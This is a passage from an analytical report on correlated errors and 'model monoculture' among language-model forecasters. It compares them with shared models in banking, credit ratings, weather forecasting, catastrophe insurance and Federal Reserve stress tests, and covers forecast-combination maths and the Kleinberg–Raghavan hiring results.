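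Each comparison covered about 70 pairs, so the best pair may have done well partly by luck. Peng and colleagues also counted one model with two different prompts or sets of information as two forecasters, so some of the useful variety may come from the prompts or information rather than the models. Still, correcting each forecaster's calibration separately did not generally explain the gains, so the weaker forecasters must have had some information that their partners lacked.

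Another reason to expect variety is "model multiplicity", where many models are equally accurate overall but give conflicting predictions about individuals. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were clearly similar, but they seldom all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety within a single model. However, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) warns that ordinary training often produces less variety than is possible.

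These findings are compatible with strongly correlated errors. Averaging fifty models with an error correlation of 0.5 reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent models, yet all fifty may rarely fail at once. A job applicant is shut out only if every employer's model rejects them, but a financial system can be in trouble when half of its banks are wrong.

### Training data, distillation, feedback and search

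Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for similar errors, but there is little direct evidence for it. Spiro compared the models' average errors on five topics with the errors human forecasters made on Metaculus before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The two sets of average errors had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both the models and the people overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

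Five topics are too few to establish this, and the technology figure for people comes from 16 questions. Shared outcomes could also have contributed. If several technology projects failed unexpectedly, anyone who forecast those questions would look too optimistic, whether or not they had read the same articles.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a bias that all 15 of their models shared. The models overestimated quantities below a threshold, typically around two million, and underestimated those above it. This bias explained only about 17% of the error that a model repeated each time it answered the same problem. After the researchers removed it, the correlation between different models' errors was still 0.60–0.69. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, which suggests that the cause is something all the models share rather than their architecture. It could be their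 training text, but Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their results don't identify the cause. Kim and colleagues, who tested many more models, found a small effect of architecture.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, would transmit errors more directly. This is plausible, but the best evidence for it in these studies is a single pair of models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A common base model or a mistake in the leaderboard's records would explain the agreement as well as distillation would. To test whether distillation transmits forecasting errors, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without another model's answers and compare their forecasts.

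Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested the effect of feedback training, in which developers tune a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. They compared versions of the open model Tülu 3 from before and after this training, asking copies of each version to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions.

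| Size of model | Error correlation between copies before feedback training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |

This is good evidence that feedback training makes copies of one model err together, but weaker evidence about models from different companies. A model that always gives the same answer has an error correlation of 1 with its own copies, so the training may only have made Tülu more consistent. The average correlation was 0.40 across four model families and 0.68 between copies of the same model. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis is closer to the comparison a bank would need. It suggests that instruction tuning, a related step in which models learn from examples of good responses, strengthens the tendency of capable models to make similar mistakes.

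Search results can make models' forecasts more alike even if their training has nothing in common. In the World Cup study, models with web access mentioned betting odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than models without it, and recent results 68 points more often. All seven models changed in the same direction. Much of what the models read was useful, since search also lowered the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512. But if the bookmakers had misjudged a team, the same mistake could have entered every forecast.

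*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) evaluates three models that searched for information and decided how prediction-market questions should resolve. Each model was about 82% accurate. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual vote did worse. The errors of DeepSeek and Llama had a correlation of 0.69, and the paper attributes the shared failures mainly to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading search results.

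The models were judging events that had already happened, which is easier than forecasting, and the paper suggests that overlapping training data may also have contributed to their similar errors. A better test would be to give the same models the same forecasting questions twice, once with a common set of articles and once with a different set for each model. If their errors were much less alike the second time, a bank could gain more independence by changing its sources than by buying another model.

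## Choosing between an accurate model and an independent one, 1969 to 2026

A bank with a good forecasting model might add a second that is equally good but very similar, or one that is less accurate but makes different mistakes. Which is better depends on whether the bank will combine the two models or use only one. It also depends on whose losses count, because the model that is best for each bank may be bad for the banking system.

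### When a worse model deserves some weight

In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published the standard rule for combining two forecasts. Suppose both models' errors average zero and have a correlation of ρ. The better model's errors have a standard deviation of σ₁, and the worse model's have a standard deviation of σ₂. If the worse model gets a weight of w and the better one gets 1 − w, then

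error variance of the combination = (1−w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1−w)ρσ₁σ₂

Now start with w = 0 and raise it slightly. The first term falls at a rate of 2σ₁², and the last rises at a rate of 2ρσ₁σ₂. The middle term barely changes, because the square of a tiny weight is tinier still. The worse model therefore improves the forecast if ρσ₁σ₂ is less than σ₁², which means

ρ < σ₁/σ₂

A model with errors 25% larger than the main model's deserves some weight if the correlation is below 1/1.25, or 0.8. If its errors are twice as large, the correlation must be below 0.5. The weight that minimises the variance is

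w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose a bank's main model has an error variance of 1. Averaging it with an equally accurate near copy, with a correlation of 0.95 between their errors, lowers the variance only to 0.975. Averaging it with a model whose errors are 25% larger, but with a correlation of 0.3, lowers the variance to 0.83. A bank that combined the two most accurate of these three models would miss most of the possible gain.

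The table shows how the value of the less accurate model depends on its correlation with the main one.

| Error correlation ρ | Variance with equal weights | Best weight on the worse model | Variance with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 39% | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 34% | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 1.02 | 24% | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | −40% | 0.95 |

A negative weight makes sense when two models make nearly the same errors and the worse one exaggerates them, because the gap between their forecasts then helps to estimate the error. If the better model forecasts growth of 3% and the worse one 4%, weights of 140% and −40% give a combined forecast of 2.6%.

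Turkmen and colleagues reach similar conclusions about language models that answer true-or-false questions. They prove that choosing the most accurate models is always best when the models' errors are independent, but not always when they are correlated. In one medical example, most of a group of GPT models gave the wrong answer, while three of four models from different companies gave the right one, even though the GPT group had the higher average accuracy (81% versus 72%). The researchers also tested a method that adds one model at a time, choosing whichever adds the most information to those already selected. They report that it consistently beat choosing the most accurate models on all three of their datasets. Grok 4 may also have added information that the other models lacked in Mantic's experiment, where it was only the third most accurate of five models but the hardest to replace.

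A bank has to estimate ρ from past errors, and ten years of quarterly forecasts provide only 40 errors for each model. With so few, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.4 to 0.75 when the true correlation is 0.6. If a bank estimates 0.9 when the truth is 0.6, and uses the weight of −40%, its error variance will be 1.37, which is worse than either the main model alone or a simple average. This helps explain why equal weights did so well for weather and epidemic forecasts. A mistaken estimate of the correlation can't make them go badly wrong, although they can't fully exploit a known correlation.

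Equal weights require a more independent second model. In the example, a simple average beats the main model only if ρ is below about 0.57, rather than 0.8. A cautious bank could give the second model a small weight, such as 20%, which would improve the forecast whenever ρ is below about 0.74.

### Ten banks with one model each

Many institutions use only one model for a given forecast, so it matters whether they all choose the same one. Suppose ten banks can either share a model that fails in 4% of years or each use an independent model that fails in 6%. In the last column of the table, the separate models still each fail in 6% of years, but in 2% of years a common cause makes all ten fail together. As before, the cost of several failures in one year is the square of their number.

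| | One shared model | Ten independent models | Ten models with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Years with no failure | 96% | 54% | 65% |
| Years in which half or more fail | 4% | 0.015% | 2% |
| Expected cost a year | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Banks with independent models fail 50% more often than banks that share one, but half or more of them fail together only about once in 6,600 years, compared with once in 25 years with the shared model. Independent models are better here if ten simultaneous failures do more than about 16 times as much harm as one. If they do only ten times as much harm, the shared model is better.

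The common cause of error removes much of the benefit of using separate models, but the banks still lose just as much accuracy. A regulator who required separate models would therefore need evidence that their worst errors were unlikely to coincide, since ten models from ten suppliers could all have been trained on data from the same calm years.

The banks' errors also remain correlated if each bank follows the rule for combining forecasts. Suppose each bank gives a weight of 66% to the same main model and 34% to a model of its own. Each private model has errors 25% larger than the main model's and a correlation of 0.3 with it and with every other private model. Combining the two models reduces each bank's error variance from 1, with the main model alone, to 0.78, the lowest that any weighting can achieve. But the correlation between any two banks' errors is still 0.83, because they all rely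 mostly on the main model. If they used only their private models, the correlation would fall to 0.3, but each bank's error variance would rise to 1.56.

### Why being different doesn't pay

If one of the ten banks switches from the shared model to an independent one, it fails in 6% of years instead of 4%. If a single failure costs 1 unit, this bank loses an extra 0.02 units a year on average. The expected cost to the system falls from 4.0 units to 3.3, because joint failures now usually involve nine banks instead of ten. The benefit to the system is more than thirty times the bank's loss, but the bank that switches receives almost none of it.

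*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* is named after the same conflict over banks' investments. A regulator must either let every bank make itself as safe as it can or require banks to differ from one another, even if this makes some of them riskier.

Banks have further reasons to use the same models as other banks. A manager whose unusual model fails will have to explain why the bank didn't use the standard one, but has an easy excuse if the standard model fails everywhere. Governments may also be more willing to rescue ten banks than one. And trading on an unusual model can lose money for years even if the model is right, which traders who doubted the Gaussian copula had reason to fear.

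A regulator could reward banks for using different models, for example by lowering capital requirements for banks whose forecast errors have a low correlation with their competitors'. But banks could then choose models that differ only because they are worse or more lenient. The correlation would also be hard to measure in the crises that matter most. It may be more practical for regulators to pay for independent models themselves and compare the results with the banks' forecasts.

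### How a more accurate algorithm can lower everyone's results

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed theoretically that a shared model can do harm even without a crisis. In their setup, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The human evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

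In a small example of what can go wrong, firms choose among three candidates, one of them outstanding. A human evaluator ranks this candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 61%. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order.) The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

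| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 43.9% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 44.2% when both use human evaluators. If the algorithm wrongly ranks that candidate last, both firms miss them, whereas a human evaluator at one firm might have caught the mistake. The chance that one of the firms hires the candidate is highest, at 89.5%, when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a human evaluator.

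Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. A firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than with its rival's ranking when the two are equally accurate. It must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. By the second condition, a firm with a human evaluator would do better if its rival also used one. Both firms would therefore do better if both used human evaluators than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm has a clear reason to adopt it, but both are still worse off than if both used human evaluators.

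The effect is like Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because every driver takes it. The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, compared with the humans, to outweigh the lost variety. In the three-candidate example, an algorithm that ranked the best candidate first 65% of the time would leave both firms better off.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one example with three candidates, the firms together do about 4% worse with the algorithm than with human evaluators. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The conditions also don't always hold. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description of ranking errors, independence has no value and firms should use the most accurate ranking. In some cases, a firm even does better with the same ranking as its rival than with an equally accurate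 independent one.

Forecasting differs from hiring because two banks can use the same inflation forecast without taking anything from each other. The result applies more directly to lending, where banks compete for the same good borrowers and a shared credit model may make them all overlook the same borrower. The result also suggests that the harm could be hard to notice, since nothing fails and each bank's new model is better than its old one.

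### Two replies from 2026

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, when each firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best possible total. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice. The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the worst total that such choices can produce, so it is at most 2. In the three-candidate example, it is only 1.02.

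The argument compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible arrangement. Under the actual choices, earlier firms will already have hired some of the people each firm would hire in the best arrangement. If those already taken account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the firms' actual hires are worth at least half as much as the best arrangement. Otherwise, more than half the value comes from people who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could then switch to the advice it would use in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as it would with those available hires. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well in total.

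The bound requires each source of advice to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, however it ranks the others. Many standard models of ranking errors, including the Mallows model, meet this condition. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. If biased advice ranks a pair correctly only half as often as incorrectly, the bound rises from 2 to 5.

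The answer that Kleinberg and colleagues call "rather reassuring" is less reassuring for banks. The worst case, a loss of half the possible value, would be enormous. The proof also assumes that every hire has a value of zero or more, whereas a bad loan can lose money. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow negative values and show that the firms' total can then be negative when it could have been positive. Most importantly, the bound concerns the average total value and gives no extra weight to simultaneous failures. Judged by average total value, the shared model was also the better choice in the example of ten banks.

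Hedden and Raghavan offer a broader, philosophical defence of monoculture. A common objection is that a person rejected by a shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. They reply that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one, whichever algorithms firms use. A firm can't hire someone who already works elsewhere, so it has to move down its list of candidates. They acknowledge that this reply doesn't work for cases like film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. Financial forecasts are often closer to film awards, because a hundred banks can all decide that the same kind of bond is safe.

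Simulations with 1,000 candidates support the earlier point that a diverse set of algorithms could be combined into one. Firms that made independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate, but firms that shared the average of all the independent estimates did slightly better still. That average depends on firms continuing to make their own estimates, so it will gradually become less valuable if every firm relies on it and stops doing its own research.

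The objection they consider perhaps most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop institutions from learning. If every bank's credit model wrongly treats taxi drivers as bad risks, no bank will lend to them and discover that they repay. In a simplified simulation of such choices, groups that learned separately were more likely to identify the better of two options than one group that shared all its information. Occasional experiments would also help a shared system, but a bank has little reason to make a loan that looks bad so that its competitors can learn from it.

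Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the harm, because a firm with new information can hire good people whom its rivals overlook. Lenders may be rewarded for being different in the same way when they find good borrowers. The reward is much weaker for a bank that foresees a rare crisis, because until the crisis comes, its caution mostly lowers its profits and its competitors may take its customers.

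### Catastrophe models in insurance

Insurers must also choose between shared and independent models when they estimate losses from hurricanes or earthquakes. A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible years of disasters, estimates the damage to the buildings an insurer covers, and applies the terms of the insurer's policies. If the insurer simulates 10,000 years, the 50th-largest annual loss is its estimate of the annual loss it should expect to reach about once in 200 years. In 2015, researchers at Oxford University and the insurer Amlin published a paper on the risks of an industry relying on a few such models.

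Suppose a widely used model puts an insurer's once-in-200-years loss at $700 million when it is really $1 billion. The insurer covers the first $200 million itself and buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the next $500 million. After a $1 billion loss, it will be $300 million short. If its competitors used the same model, many of them will be short at the same time. Their reinsurers may also have too little capital if they relied on that model to estimate how often they would have to pay.

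A few decades of records aren't nearly enough to test an estimate of a once-in-200-years loss. Insurers therefore often can't tell which model is more accurate, which makes independence relatively more attractive. If two models seem equally good, the rule for combining forecasts gives the second a positive weight unless their errors are perfectly correlated. A large difference between their estimates is also useful, because an insurer whose models estimate losses of $700 million and $1.1 billion knows before the storm that it may need more reinsurance.

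### The Federal Reserve's stress-test models

Large US banks share a model because their supervisor requires it. Each year, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much these banks would lose in a severe recession, and the results help determine how much capital they must hold. The 2026 test covers 32 banks. In its scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

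In October 2025, the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 to propose disclosing more about these models (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). The published documents would generally include each model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its assumptions, limitations and possible alternatives (Federal Reserve memo, 2025). The public could also comment on the scenarios and on major changes to the models.

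In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, explains why he voted against the Board's proposal. He warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks invest less in their own risk management and concentrate on passing the Federal Reserve's test. They might then all buy assets that the published models treat too favourably.

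Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a severe recession, but the model predicts 4% for one and 8% for the other. A bank with $50 billion in each has a predicted loss of $6 billion, which matches the real loss. Once the bank can see the model, it may move all $100 billion into the loans with the lower predicted loss. The prediction falls to $4 billion, while the real loss would still be $6 billion. If ten such banks do the same, their predicted losses will be $20 billion too low in total, and they will all hold the same kind of loan. Arrangers of CDOs exploited the rating agencies' published models in much the same way.

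The argument for openness is also strong. A governor who supported the proposal argued in a Federal Reserve statement (2025) that public feedback would help the Board improve its models. Outsiders found the error in Uzbekistan's growth figures because they could examine the data, and a similar mistake in a secret stress-test model could go unnoticed for years. Banks also have a reasonable claim to know how their supervisor calculates a requirement that costs them money.

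But the people most likely to study the stress-test models have a stake in the results. Barr expects banks to object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements and ignore those that lower them. If a model has ten errors that raise requirements and ten that lower them, and the Board corrects only those that banks report, the model will become less accurate overall. Academics and other outsiders could reduce this bias by commenting, though few have as much money at stake as the banks.

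Barr also criticises a plan for the model of banks' income to rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses. He thinks this would encourage banks to make optimistic estimates. It would also make the supervisor's model less independent of the banks it is meant to check.

In February 2026, the Board kept banks' existing stress-related capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on the new models before using them. On 30 September 2026, it approved the final rules by another 6–1 vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr again cast the only vote against, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This should make it somewhat harder to prepare for a single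 scenario.

The rules also base capital requirements on the average of two years' results, starting in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to reduce their year-to-year volatility by about half. Averaging alone could do this if the results of different years are independent, because each new result replaces one from two years earlier and counts for only half of the average. But averaging also makes requirements respond more slowly to real danger. If a bank's result rises from 3% to 5% because its loans have become riskier, its requirement will rise only to 4% in the first year.

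It is too early to know whether publishing the models will make banks more alike. Before 2028, researchers could compare the banks' own estimates of stress losses with the Federal Reserve's, and check whether banks are buying more of the assets for which its models project smaller losses. If the estimates converge and the banks' holdings become more similar, the evidence for Barr's warning will be much stronger. If only the estimates converge, the result will be harder to interpret, since banks might be learning from a better model.

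## Which lessons carry over to language models

Large US banks know they share the Federal Reserve's stress-test models and will be able to read the equations. But a bank that buys forecasts from an AI company may not know which language model produced them or which other banks use it. The table compares language models with the older cases on this and five other points.

| Forecasts | Time until scoring | Main shared inputs | Can forecasts change the outcome? | Do rules require or reward the model? | Is its origin documented? | Range of uses |
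|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-risk models | A day, but crises are rare | Recent prices | Yes, if limits force sales | Yes | Partly | Trading losses |
| Credit ratings | Years | Short loan histories | Yes, through lending and forced sales | Yes, but less since 2010 | Partly | Defaults |
| Recession forecasts | Up to two years | Official statistics, market prices | Somewhat | Rarely | Partly | National economies |
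| Weather models | Hours to days | Observations, ERA5 | No | Rarely | Mostly | Weather |
| Epidemic hubs | Weeks | Case reports | Yes, if people react | Rarely | Mostly | A few diseases |
| Climate scenarios | Decades | One damage function | Yes, through policy | In some stress tests | Yes | Climate risk |
| Language models | Days to decades | Training text, news, market prices | Depends on the use | Depends on policy | Rarely in full | Almost any subject |

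### Hidden common inputs

Models with different brand names can still depend on the same inputs, and this lesson applies to language models with little change. Competing developers trained their weather models on the same reconstruction of past weather, and Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

The origin of a language-model forecast is harder to trace. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which didn't describe the scaffold used. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers, such as Mistral, don't state when their models' training data end. A buyer who wants a second opinion should therefore ask each forecasting company which language models, search services and market prices it uses.

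Competition for accuracy may also make the inputs more alike. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of 48 bot makers from the spring 2026 tournament, compared 33 features of the bots with their scores. The features most strongly linked to high scores were using GPT-5.4 for the final answer and checking similar questions or prediction markets. If other makers copied both, more bots would depend on one model and the same market prices. Neither link was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of features tested. But four features passed the usual 5% test before that adjustment, and chance alone would produce only one or two, so some of the links may be real.

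### Agreement in unusual conditions

The lesson that dependence should be judged in unusual conditions also carries over. Banks' trading results had low correlations in ordinary times, and ordinary bad years revealed little wrong with the Gaussian copula. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that an unusual case could make every AI agent built on similar models fail at once, and that their supervisors would see only that the agents agreed. It doesn't document such a failure, but it sensibly advises supervisors to treat unanimous answers about a novel situation as a warning sign.

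Language models make this easier to test because they are cheap to run. Spiro spent about $20–30 to collect three models' forecasts on 568 questions. A bank could therefore compare several models on hundreds of invented crises, though this would not show which model was right. Past crises have known outcomes to check against, but those outcomes may be in the models' training data.

### Why past events make poor tests

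Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which answers leak into tests on past events. The simplest is that a model may know more than its developer states. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date. (It could have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October.)

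Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to pretend not to know.

Search tools can leak answers as well. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results were mostly about US politics. The date had no special link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, so the search engine was using later information to rank old pages.

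Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could only be known in 2025 if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published test were trivial for a similar reason.

These leaks matter more for a test of shared failure than for a test of average accuracy. If five models have all memorized the crash of 2008, all five will "predict" it, and a bank may conclude that they are unlikely to all miss the next one. The safest approach is to test only on events after the newest model's release. But if that model was released six months ago, the test covers only six months, which probably include no crisis.

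A ranking can also reward gambling. Suppose a test has 100 questions that all depend on one election, which either party is equally likely to win. A model that answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A model that answers as if one party were certain to win scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. But if ten models each pick a party at random and answer this way, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one gets a perfect score and tops the ranking. Institutions that all buy the top model will then share an overconfident model. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since a model that gambles is unlikely to win every time.

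### Fast scoring and forecast hubs

Weather centres improved partly because they could check every forecast within days. Language-model forecasters have the same advantage on questions that resolve soon. Tournament questions often resolve within months, which helps bot makers find faults quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions one who discovered that a mistake in units had lost them 80 points on a single question.

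Fast scoring helps much less with rare events. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions in a test concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the 50% events, and gets a Brier score of 0.125. Another has no skill on the rare events but lowers the average score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster ranks higher because its overall score is lower, at 0.099, although a bank worried about a crisis would prefer the first.

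Checking a small probability also takes many questions. Distinguishing a 3% risk from a 1% risk with reasonable confidence requires about 300 independent questions, and questions that all depend on one crisis are far from independent.

By the time a language model's forecast for 2031 can be scored, few people will still be using that model. Weather centres also replace their models, but they can test a new physics-based model on the weather of 1995 because it contains no record of that weather. Testing a new language model on past events is less reliable because its training data may include the outcomes.

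A forecast hub for language models would be easy to build, and the Metaculus tournament already provides much of what it would need. Finding independent entrants would be harder. Metaculus ran 62 of the tournament's 173 bots, nearly all with the same prompt, so a simple median of all the entries would give that prompt a lot of weight.

Metaculus also tested how many bots are worth combining by comparing teams of the best bots with professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean a tie. The best single bot scored −4.5, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and much larger teams did clearly worse. Correlated errors could explain why adding more bots soon stopped helping, but not why it made the forecasts worse. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots added to the larger teams.

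Human professionals might be useful entrants. They outscored the bot team on 64% of the 99 questions that both answered, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins, so the average scores were close. The two groups must have given quite different forecasts on some questions, so combining their forecasts might work better than using either group's alone. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. A hub would need a similar rule, and it should also ask entrants to name their underlying models.

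### Rules that reward one model

Rules made it costly for banks to avoid VaR and for investors to ignore credit ratings. Whether the same happens with language models depends on policy. If a supervisor lowered capital requirements for banks that used an approved language model, a bank that distrusted the model would have to hold more capital than its competitors to act on its own view.

An approved model could also become outdated quickly. Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, report that the same GPT-4o bot finished 4th, 17th and 44th in three consecutive tournaments. Its rivals were improving, so the fall in rank doesn't prove that its forecasts got worse. But *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Access to news reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

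A rule requiring banks to use one version of a language model would tie them to an ageing model, while a rule requiring one supplier would move them all to each new version at the same time. Supervisors could avoid both problems by setting a standard of accuracy and letting banks choose how to meet it, though banks might still all choose the top-ranked model.

### One model in many fields

No older case is a good guide to what happens when one model serves many fields. A fault in a value-at-risk model doesn't affect forecasts of hospital admissions. But a bank, a flood insurer and a health ministry could all use the same language model, so a fault in it could affect all their forecasts.

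Spiro's results suggest that some errors occur in more than one field. The table shows the average error for three models, and for human forecasters on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release. A positive figure means the forecasts overstated the chance of "yes".

| Field | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | +8 points | 0 |
| Geopolitics | +7 | +7 |
| Health | +12 | −2 |
| Society | +17 | +13 |
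| Technology | +25 | +25 |

The models leaned towards "yes" in all five fields. Some fields had only 20 to 40 questions, so the exact sizes of the lean are unreliable. But if a current model has a similar lean, its users in every field will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

These figures also complicate Spiro's conclusion that models inherit their biases from human writing. Models and people had similar errors in geopolitics, society and technology, but in economics and health the models leaned towards "yes" and the people did not. The correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of errors doesn't reveal this difference, because a constant bias doesn't affect a correlation. Models may well inherit some errors that people share, but they seem to also have a bias of their own.

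False memories can also spread one error across forecasts in different fields. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) finds that confident but false recall of past facts is the main reason that language models disagree with prediction markets across subjects. False recall does more damage than not remembering at all. If a model wrongly recalls that a central bank cut interest rates last spring, its forecasts of mortgage defaults, the exchange rate and government borrowing could all start from the same mistake.

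Errors in several fields could make a crisis harder to manage. A government that used the banks' model to forecast its tax revenue might be short of money just when the banks needed help. A supervisor who compared forecast errors only among banks would miss this danger.

Models' errors could also spread to people who consult them. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open on Metaculus when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. After allowing for movement towards the correct answer, the human crowd had moved about 2% of the way from its earlier forecast to the language models' forecasts. The 95% interval ran from −3% to 7%, so the result is compatible with no influence. But this is weak evidence of safety, because the later human forecasts dated from early 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and the models in the comparison did not yet exist.

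### When a supplier changes its model

A supplier can also change many institutions' forecasts on the same day by replacing a model. Suppose fifty banks use a model that estimates a 20% chance of recession, and its replacement estimates 35%. All fifty might cut lending at once, although the economy hasn't changed. By contrast, when VaR rises at many banks together, it reflects a real change in market prices.

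Most developers don't alter a model version after releasing it, according to Paleka and colleagues. A bank that specifies an exact version, rather than always using the latest, can therefore decide when to switch, at least until the supplier withdraws that version.

The banks should change their forecasts if the new version is more accurate, but a higher version number doesn't guarantee that it is. In the spring tournament, Metaculus gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the same prompt and news service. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, but the margins of error overlapped widely, so the results don't show which is better.

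Before a bank switches to a new version of a model, it can run the old and new versions on the same questions. It needs to allow for randomness, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. As a rough guide, *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that one small model's forecasts changed by an average of 6 percentage points when it answered the same questions twice. If the changes follow a normal distribution, a difference of up to 15 points on a single question could easily be chance. Over 200 questions, random changes mostly cancel out, so an average shift of more than about one point would probably be real. Larger models may vary less, so each bank should measure the randomness in its own system.

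A bank can compare model versions to learn what to expect, but that doesn't stop fifty banks from switching at the same time. Suppliers could help by keeping old versions available for longer, so that banks could switch at different times.

### How much variety users add

Two banks that use the same language model can still give it different prompts, data and scaffolds. The evidence suggests that different data are more useful than different prompts.

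*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that prompts had a negligible effect on accuracy overall, although two of them made every model less accurate. Prompts could still add variety, because, as *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out, prompts with similar average accuracy can lead to different answers on individual questions. But Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that neither new prompts nor more random sampling was enough to restore variety in book reviews. The models wrote positive reviews even of books that had divided readers.

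These findings are compatible if different prompts spread out a model's answers without removing its underlying bias. Suppose the error that all users share has a variance of 1 and each user's private error has a variance of 0.25, so the error correlation between users is 0.8. If each user adopts a different prompt, and this raises the private variance to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5. A lower correlation is not always an improvement, because in this case the shared error is as large as before and each user's forecast has become less accurate.

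Copies of the same model can add information to a forecast if they see different data. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini up to 30 documents about each of 375 prediction-market questions. Every copy received the most relevant half, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged forecasts and reasons and revised their answers, and the system combined the results. The combined forecasts' Brier score was 0.178, 12–18% better than the strongest alternatives. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when every copy received the same documents.

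Li and colleagues also calculate how much the split should reduce error correlation. If the common documents and each copy's own documents contribute equal variance to its error, the correlation is 0.5. But this assumes the copies have nothing else in common, when they are the same model and are forecasting the same outcome. If these shared factors add a third component of error with the same variance, the correlation is 0.67, and the three copies are equivalent to only 1.3 independent forecasters.

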